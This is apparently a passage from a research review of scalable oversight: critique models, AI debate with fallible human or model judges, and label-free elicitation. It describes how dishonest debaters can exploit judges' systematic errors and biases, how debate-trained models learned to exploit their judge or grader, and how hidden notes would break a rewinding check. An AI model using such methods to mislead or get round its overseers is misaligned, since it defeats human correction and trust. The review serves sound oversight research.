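On QuALITY, participants sent the same number of messages whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that people could hardly use prior knowledge to answer questions about a story they had no time to read. Skimming must have given them some answers, since they scored 48.6% alone and guessing would give 25%. On the other questions, they seem to have done more than defer to the model. On MMLU, combining four people's answers by vote added 8.8 points without the model and only 2.6 with it, as we would expect if they were accepting the same wrong answers from it. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it, so people who consulted the same model still made different mistakes.

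The participants' notes suggest that they asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer and then searched the story for the quotation. This lets someone check an answer without reading 5,000 words, and it makes an invented quotation easy to spot. But a real quotation can still mislead. In the story about Susan's party, an assistant could correctly quote the friend saying that she is too sick to come, and leave out the line in which all five friends arrive.

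Participants found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to rely on weak evidence or things that weren't in the story. That is discouraging for paraphrase, which is almost entirely interpretation, though none of the experiments in this section used a paraphrase task.

### When people know little about the subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants could rarely rely on their own knowledge. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

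In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which is significantly less often. Those who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

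*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of both experiments, describes what happened when the model was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 of them (38%) got it right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies.

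People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The comparison was exploratory, but making people consider the other answer could plausibly have this benefit. Looking for contradictions is less promising because, like any consistency check, it misses mistakes that the model repeats.

#### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

People in the main experiment had much more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

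The suggested questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and neither group beat the model. Subject experts looked at the suggestions for the twelve problems GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, online research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". People who interpret their findings correctly should, on average, become less confident in false answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

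Another ten people answered the same questions using online research but without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 clustered around the model's accuracy, as they would if most people mostly deferred to it. The group of ten was small and recruited separately, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answers holds back the best researchers and helps the worst.

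Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, with lay judges answering in specialised subjects and suggestions of middling quality. They write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", and they don't rule out benefits from a longer debate or from expert judges. An ordinary reader is much better placed to check a short passage than a freelancer is to check a point of surgery. But the results do show that extra time and a search engine don't reliably correct a judge's initial trust in the model.

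### Critiques written by a model

A critique model lists what might be wrong with an answer, whereas a supporting argument mainly gives the reader reasons to believe it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to critique summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see eight critiques from the model.

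For the experiment, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for reviewers working alone. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

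McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code. It caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. CriticGPT could find more bugs by making more claims, but then more of the claims were false. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

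McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, that person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in 6% of cases. This shows that "flawless" labels can be wrong, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. There were also no true labels to show how often a critique had persuaded a reviewer to reject a good answer.

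#### False alarms against an accurate model

False alarms matter more as the model under review gets better. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 20 wrong. A critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, which gives 18 justified objections and 98 false alarms. A judge who accepts every justified objection and half of the false alarms corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 49, so the final answers contain 51 errors instead of 20. To do better than accepting every answer the model gives, the judge would have to dismiss more than four in five false alarms.

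A judge who can't tell good objections from bad ones would make the labels worse, even with a critic that finds nearly every mistake. McAleese and colleagues worry that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. A critic that misleads every judge in the same way creates errors they all share.

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, closer together than the original reviewers' 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is very weak evidence that the critique made the ratings more alike, because it covers only one paper and compares two different sets of people.

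#### Checking that a critic found the real flaw

A critic can correctly call an answer flawed for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to measure this with five datasets of long solutions to problems in subjects such as medicine, mathematics, science and programming. Experts have confirmed which solutions are correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded the error. A critic has to decide whether each solution is flawed and, if so, name the flaw. Researchers can then count how often it objects to a correct solution and how often it recognizes a flawed solution but names the wrong flaw.

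These two abilities don't always go together. On one set of science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether solutions were flawed but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about computer programs through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. On flawed medical solutions, the best model named the error 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

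The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The human scores are also uncertain. Several clinicians produced the medical answers together, so one clinician is a weak comparison, and the low scores on faulty arguments may partly reflect real disagreement about what the main fault is. Another language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, and it could have favoured some styles of explanation. Still, a similar dataset for reading comprehension would be valuable because it could distinguish a critic that points to the overlooked sentence from one that merely sounds doubtful.

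### What assistance has to beat

People can do better with an assistant than without one just by copying a better model, so that improvement is too weak a test. Assisted people should at least beat the model alone, and they often don't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

Assisted judges should also beat simple ways of dividing the work. In the deference strategy, people answer what they know and accept the model's answer otherwise. Another strategy is to let the model answer when it is confident and give people the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 model-written sentences that a checker had to judge accurate or inaccurate.

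| Who checks the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence that the AI found | 91.3% |

The AI passed only 280 sentences to people. It was right on 60.5% of these and the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%, so people helped here even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. Showing them search results and quotations helped further. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much, which fits the effect of GPT-4's answers on the freelancers. The benefit of seeing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so a short experiment may overstate how much an assistant will help experienced annotators.

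Dividing the work this way leaves a serious gap, because by these figures about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were confident answers that no person checked. The method can raise accuracy, but it can't find a model's confident errors, which are the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

A fair test should therefore report separately how often assisted people reject the model's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. The true labels must come from someone who did not see the assistant's output. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with what they call open consultancy, in which the judge reads the model's chosen answer and its argument for it. They also want tests on harder questions and with stronger models, since a method that works only while people know things the model doesn't will stop working as models improve.

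Such tests need many questions when the model is accurate. If a model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers and people catch ten of them, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%, and measuring it to within ten points would take nearly 5,000 questions. Planting errors, as Saunders's and McAleese's teams did, provides more mistakes to catch with far fewer questions, but people may find planted errors easier or harder to notice than the model's own.

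## Debate before a judge who makes unknown errors

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people can't settle unaided. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so it gains from exposing the other's mistakes. For example, a model can mislead the judge with a genuine quotation by leaving out the line that contradicts it, but its opponent has a reason to supply that line.

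In the story about Susan's party, one debater could quote the sick friend saying she can't come and conclude she did not recover. The other only has to quote the line in which all five friends turn up. A judge who has never read the story can then see which answer fits both quotations.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's central premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole account consistent, and an honest opponent can refute it by finding a single flaw. If that is true, models trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly.

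Debate can also shrink a question until a person can answer it. Suppose one debater, Alice, presents a calculation with a million steps, and the other, Bob, says the result is wrong. Alice states the result she reached halfway, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. *AI Safety via Debate* proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how little the judge has to read. In one of its procedures, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that place.

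The original proposal included a small experiment where the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

The same efficiency makes the judge's mistakes more dangerous, because one verdict on one step settles the debate and the debaters choose the step. If the judge would be wrong about 1% of Alice's million steps, there are 10,000 places where a dishonest Bob could attack a sound calculation and win. High average accuracy is therefore little protection if Bob can predict where the judge will be wrong.

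### Experiments in which only the debaters see the story

Most of the experiments with human judges use QuALITY. The debaters can read the story, but the judge either can't or doesn't have enough time to.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the two earliest studies in 2022. People who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who had not read the whole story chose between them. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments. In the one-round study, showing judges extracts that another person had picked from the story did help.

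In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues allowed much fuller exchanges. Human debaters could reveal short quotations from the story as they argued, and the judge saw no other part of it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and weaker models as judges.

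| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one or two rounds | People | People | No clear difference from debate | – | No clear gain |
| Michael | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan | Models | Weaker models | 48% | – | 76% |
| Khan | Models | People | 60% | – | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, and the judges became more accurate, which counts in debate's favour. When both debaters became more persuasive, the one arguing for the correct answer gained more, whereas rewarding a single model for persuasion can teach it to argue convincingly for wrong answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The errors that Michael and colleagues analysed suggest a similar trend. They traced 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate to mistakes by the honest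 debater, which better debaters would make less often. In consultancy, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from experts who kept the important evidence from the judge, which better experts would presumably do more often.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used models in every role and added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and coding. On reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate again made judges more accurate than they were when answering alone. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

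#### Why the results differ

One reason is that the later debates gave the judge more evidence. Parrish's judges read one or two rounds of argument, and were helped by extracts from the story but not by the arguments. The later judges saw each side produce quotations and challenge the other's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from arguing and how much from two well-informed debaters finding the right paragraph. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that finding evidence explains some of debate's advantage, because the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

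Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%, whereas a judge who always believed a model that is right on 95% of questions would score 95%, well above the 84% and 88% in the table. Kenton and colleagues ran a somewhat fairer test by letting the model choose which answer to defend. Judges then accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

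Hiding the story from the judge is only one way to imitate a gap in ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its research plans, notes that hiding the story leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Using a weaker model as the judge also weakens the reasoning, perhaps so much that the judge can't follow the arguments. It isn't clear that either method is a good approximation of a person supervising a model that reasons better than people do.

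Paraphrase resembles the tasks with no hidden text because the judge already has both sentences, so a debater can only argue about what they mean. None of these studies tested paraphrase, and the mixed results on tasks with no hidden text give little reason to expect gains as large as those on QuALITY.

### Weaker models as judges

Developers who use debate to train models will want many more verdicts than people can give, and a weaker model is the obvious substitute for a human judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate. It measures ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. It then calculates how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversaw a stronger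 one still. With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% in the other three games. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge produce more accurate reward labels, which are verdicts on whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, unlike in the QuALITY experiments. The researchers compared this setup with one that had no critic. They used competitive programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so they could check every verdict against the true answer.

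They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right solutions and for recognising wrong ones. They also read the judges' responses to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution independently.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
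| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly summarised what the critic said. This explanation fits the data, but five pairings are too few to test it well. The gain in the top row also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

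The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps training more than accepting more right solutions would, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning. Rebuttals added no measurable gain beyond the critic's opening statement, so during judging, this kind of debate works much like the critiques that Saunders's and McAleese's teams gave to reviewers.

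Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. This check requires true labels, which they had because a program can test code, but a supervisor who relies on error-prone annotators lacks them.

They measured labels without training a model on them, but other teams have trained models through debate. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, training debaters against copies of themselves on QuALITY raised judge accuracy by about 4%. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that uses a model's feedback in place of a person's (RLAIF). They found that models trained through debate learned to exploit their grader less than models trained with the standard method. In another 2026 experiment, debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical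 reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that a judge too weak to tell which argument is better will pick the right answer only about half the time, however capable the debaters are. This is because a debate always ends with two opposing answers.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge claims about obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject, which made them more likely to choose the wrong claim. Each judge chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus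 4.5, and chose again. The judges knew less than the debaters, but the researchers did not hide a text from them.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy doesn't, but the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so anything that made its members doubt their first answer would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. The consultancy group was already close to 50%. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, a final score of 57.6% is also not reliably better than guessing, and chance could explain the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores.

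Human judges were right more often when they were more confident. After reading a debate on a claim, 61.3% of them judged it correctly, compared with 75% of the roughly 28% who gave a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Keeping only confident verdicts would improve the labels, though a quarter of them would still be wrong.

The leading models were more accurate than people even before they read a debate, but debate helped them less reliably. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. Debate moved the first group from 91.4% to 93.4% and the second from 13.1% to 8.1%, so on average each group ended slightly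 closer to the belief it was given. If a panel of judges shares a misconception, debate could strengthen it in the same way. However, these judges may only have been following instructions, and some other models given the same false beliefs corrected themselves.

#### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes by exploiting the judge's cognitive biases. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add fallacies or exploit first impressions. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

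The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself, although all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none in the opposite direction. This selection may have made the effect larger than careless rhetoric would produce, but training a debater also selects for rhetoric that sways the judge.

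The study rewrote only one side at a time. In training, both debaters would learn the same tricks, and the effects might largely cancel out. A trick that helps only the liar, such as exploiting a question on which nearly every judge misreads the evidence in the liar's favour, would be worse.

### Letting the opponent overwrite some of the judge's answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to guard against a judge's unknown errors. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat her. Before they begin, Bob chooses a set of at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

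This protects against a false claim that depends on the judge's mistakes. If the assumption is true, Bob can put exactly those mistakes in his set and correct them. Alice then in effect faces a judge who makes no errors, and she loses. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice wins with a true claim only if she has an argument that would survive any set of changes of that size.

Suppose an argument about a long story depends on the judge's answers to 100 equally common small questions, and ε is 5%. Bob can then change five answers.

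| What Alice needs | Judge's answers in her favour | After Bob's changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 100 passages to support her | 70 | 65 | Alice |
| More than half of 100 passages to support her | 53 | 48 | Bob |
| Every step in a chain of 100 to hold | 100 | 95 | Bob |

A debater with a large body of evidence wins despite 30 exceptions, while one with a flawless chain of reasoning loses. The protocol therefore works better for claims with many separate pieces of evidence, such as whether a character is kind, than for claims that depend on one sentence, such as whether Susan's friend recovered. Losing doesn't show that a claim is false, because Alice could lose when she defends the claim and also when she defends its opposite.

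The supporting answers must also be independent of each other. If 40 of the 70 favourable answers depend on the same misreading of the opening chapter, far more than 5% of the answers are wrong and Bob's allowance is too small. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle research questions, because those forms have no good way to add up pieces of evidence that share a source. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

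Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited ability. With realistic debaters, Bob could use only sets of questions he can describe efficiently. Irving expects something useful would still hold, but isn't confident.

#### Which questions the fraction refers to

Whether people are wrong on 1% of questions depends on which questions you count. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters steer towards.

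Suppose a human judge gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and these are exactly the questions that contain a recognisable kind of trap, such as a story that corrects itself a few lines later. A debater who has learned this can steer the argument until half of its questions contain such traps. The judge will then get half of the debate's questions wrong, despite still getting 99% of ordinary questions right.

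The debater in this example has made the traps 50 times as common as usual. In general, if a debate makes no kind of question more than *k* times as common as it normally is, then

error rate in the debate ≤ *k* × ε

When *k* is 2, a 1% error rate stays at or below 2%. But a debater who benefits from the judge's mistakes has an incentive to make *k* large.

Developers could instead measure ε over the questions that come up in debates. Irving points out that they can at least observe these questions by running the trained debaters. They would then need evidence that people answer nearly all of them correctly. That is a much stronger claim than that people answer ordinary questions correctly, and further training could make it false, because the debaters would keep searching for new kinds of questions.

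#### Writing down Bob's choices

Bob wants to overwrite far too many questions to list, so Irving borrows a device from cross-examination, a form of debate that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020. They had found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language and changing its meaning later. Under cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which can't adapt its answer to what has happened since.

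In Irving's version, the developers save a copy of Bob before the debate and call it Cliff. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, they ask Cliff.
2. They restore Cliff to the saved state after each answer, so that it can't adjust its later answers to its earlier ones.
3. They put a random sample of questions to Cliff and check that it rejects no more than a fraction ε.
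4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob decides the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

If ε is 1%, for example, Cliff should reject at most about ten of 1,000 sampled questions. If it rejected 30, Bob would be claiming too large a share.

The weakness is that Cliff has to know, before anyone has made an argument, which of the judge's answers will matter. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can involve overlapping questions and Bob's allowance can't simply be divided among them.

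Nobody can fully test this with human debaters either, because people can't be restored to an earlier state of mind. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another of its lists of research problems, notes that newer experiments with people have left out cross-examination and asks whether anyone can reproduce its benefit.

#### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked in a comment on the proposal how anyone could measure ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but Dai objected that many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare people's answers with.

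Irving replied with two suggestions. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time, and then compare ordinary judges' answers with the experts'. This would work for hurried readers of QuALITY stories, because a patient reader can find their mistakes. It would miss any mistake that the experts share, and developers would need to know which distribution of questions to sample from, which Irving concedes is hard.

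The other suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, which could easily be smaller than the judges' true error rate, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Dai also objects that perhaps no interesting argument would survive. Suppose the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Bob can overwrite the judge's answers to all of them without coming near his limit, so Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim without the judge.

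Irving's reply doesn't address this example. The example is a serious problem if ε is measured over all the questions people might meet, because the questions about a single story are a tiny share of those too, so a 1% allowance would let Bob overwrite everything the judge says about the story. Measuring ε over only the questions that arise in the debate removes the problem, as in the example with 100 passages, but the guarantee then depends on the judge's accuracy on questions that the debaters helped to choose.

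### Later theorems

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to identify which arguments can survive some errors. One motive was the obfuscated argument, a problem Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a flaw that the honest opponent, who is no more capable, can't find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate that avoids this problem when a question can be broken into parts so that small errors about the parts don't change the answer to the whole.

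*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same class of questions. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either pick a sub-claim to dispute next or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows this, she loses at once.

They illustrate this with a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single wrong one could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, he can object to the argument itself.

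The saving is large when each sub-claim needs an argument of its own. With three such layers, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement is at least one in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch Alice 95% of the time. An exhaustive check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, statements.

The proof treats the judge's answers as correct. If the judge makes only a few mistakes and an honest Alice can foresee them, she can concede those papers and still have a majority. But if most of the judge's answers are wrong in the same direction, the theorem confirms the wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better on these questions if it treats human judgment as a black box and uses only the answers. Extending debate further would therefore require some knowledge of how people's judgments are structured, which could include how they go wrong.

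In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater because debate works only if one of the two models argues for the truth. They call a procedure robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers it uses are changed. A single model states what people would answer to every question the procedure uses and proves that its result follows from those answers. A checker then asks people a few of the questions. For a robust procedure, the result can be wrong only if more than a fraction ε of the stated answers are wrong. With ε at 5%, checking 60 random answers would then find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

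Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by restoring the model to a saved state between questions, much as Irving does with Cliff. In a test with a digit-recognising program in place of a person, the checker needed a median of about 76 answers, while the largest calculation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if a dishonest model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

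Here ε is measured over the questions that the procedure itself uses. The checker picks some of these questions at random, so no debater can steer the check towards the judge's weak points. The method establishes the result that people's actual answers would give, which is right only if people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the procedure's questions. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, but neither measure would do much about shared errors.

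*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, is the theoretical work that most directly concerns erring judges. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, and a varied jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models and found no significant improvement from three jurors to seven when every juror was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. During discussion, outnumbered jurors gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in juries of three). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed juries of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those jurors differed in both persona and underlying model, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered.

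## Supervision that needs fewer human answers

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the answers that people give. Developers can instead ask people for less, by using no human labels, collecting them only for easy questions, or asking annotators only to rule out one wrong option. Fewer human answers mean fewer human mistakes, but each approach depends on assumptions that are hard to check without true labels.

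### Eliciting answers without labels

A pretrained model has read so much text that it has probably learned what makes two sentences paraphrases, even if nobody has trained it to label them. Elicitation means getting the model to use such knowledge. Weak-to-strong training does this with flawed labels, whereas *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside labels. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label a set of items and searches for the labels that fit together best. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

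ICM scores a complete set of labels as follows:

score = α × (sum over items of log P(item's label, given all the other labelled items)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model could guess each label from the others. To calculate it, the program puts the other labelled items in the model's prompt and records the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. The second part counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

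Suppose the model has to label three claims about Susan's party as true or false: the sick friend recovered, she was still sick on the day, and all five friends came. The rule is that the first two claims can't both be true. The table compares three of the eight possible labellings, using invented probabilities and an α of 1.

| Recovered | Still sick | All came | Probability of each label, given the other two | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
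|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.90, 0.45, 0.90 | −1.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| True | True | True | 0.80, 0.55, 0.95 | −0.87 | 1 | −1.87 |
| False | True | True | 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 | −2.48 | 0 | −2.48 |

Labelling every claim true gives the most predictable labels of the three, because a model given two claims marked "true" tends to predict the same label for a third. The penalty for contradictions rules this labelling out, so the correct one scores highest. The hurried reader's labelling comes last only because this imaginary model assigns it a low probability. If the model tended to make the same mistakes about the story, the hurried reader's labels would be the predictable ones and ICM would select them.

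#### The search

Two thousand yes/no items have far too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM builds up its labels step by step.

1. It gives random labels to about eight items.
2. It picks another item and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the items labelled so far. It can also pick an item again, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
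4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and drops as the search goes on.

A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 10 and a 14% chance at a temperature of 1. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling too soon on a poor set of labels. In a test with 128 items, ICM took between two and four steps per item.

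#### Results

Wen and colleagues tried ICM on four yes/no tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that used labels from different sources.

| Task | Reference labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
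|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
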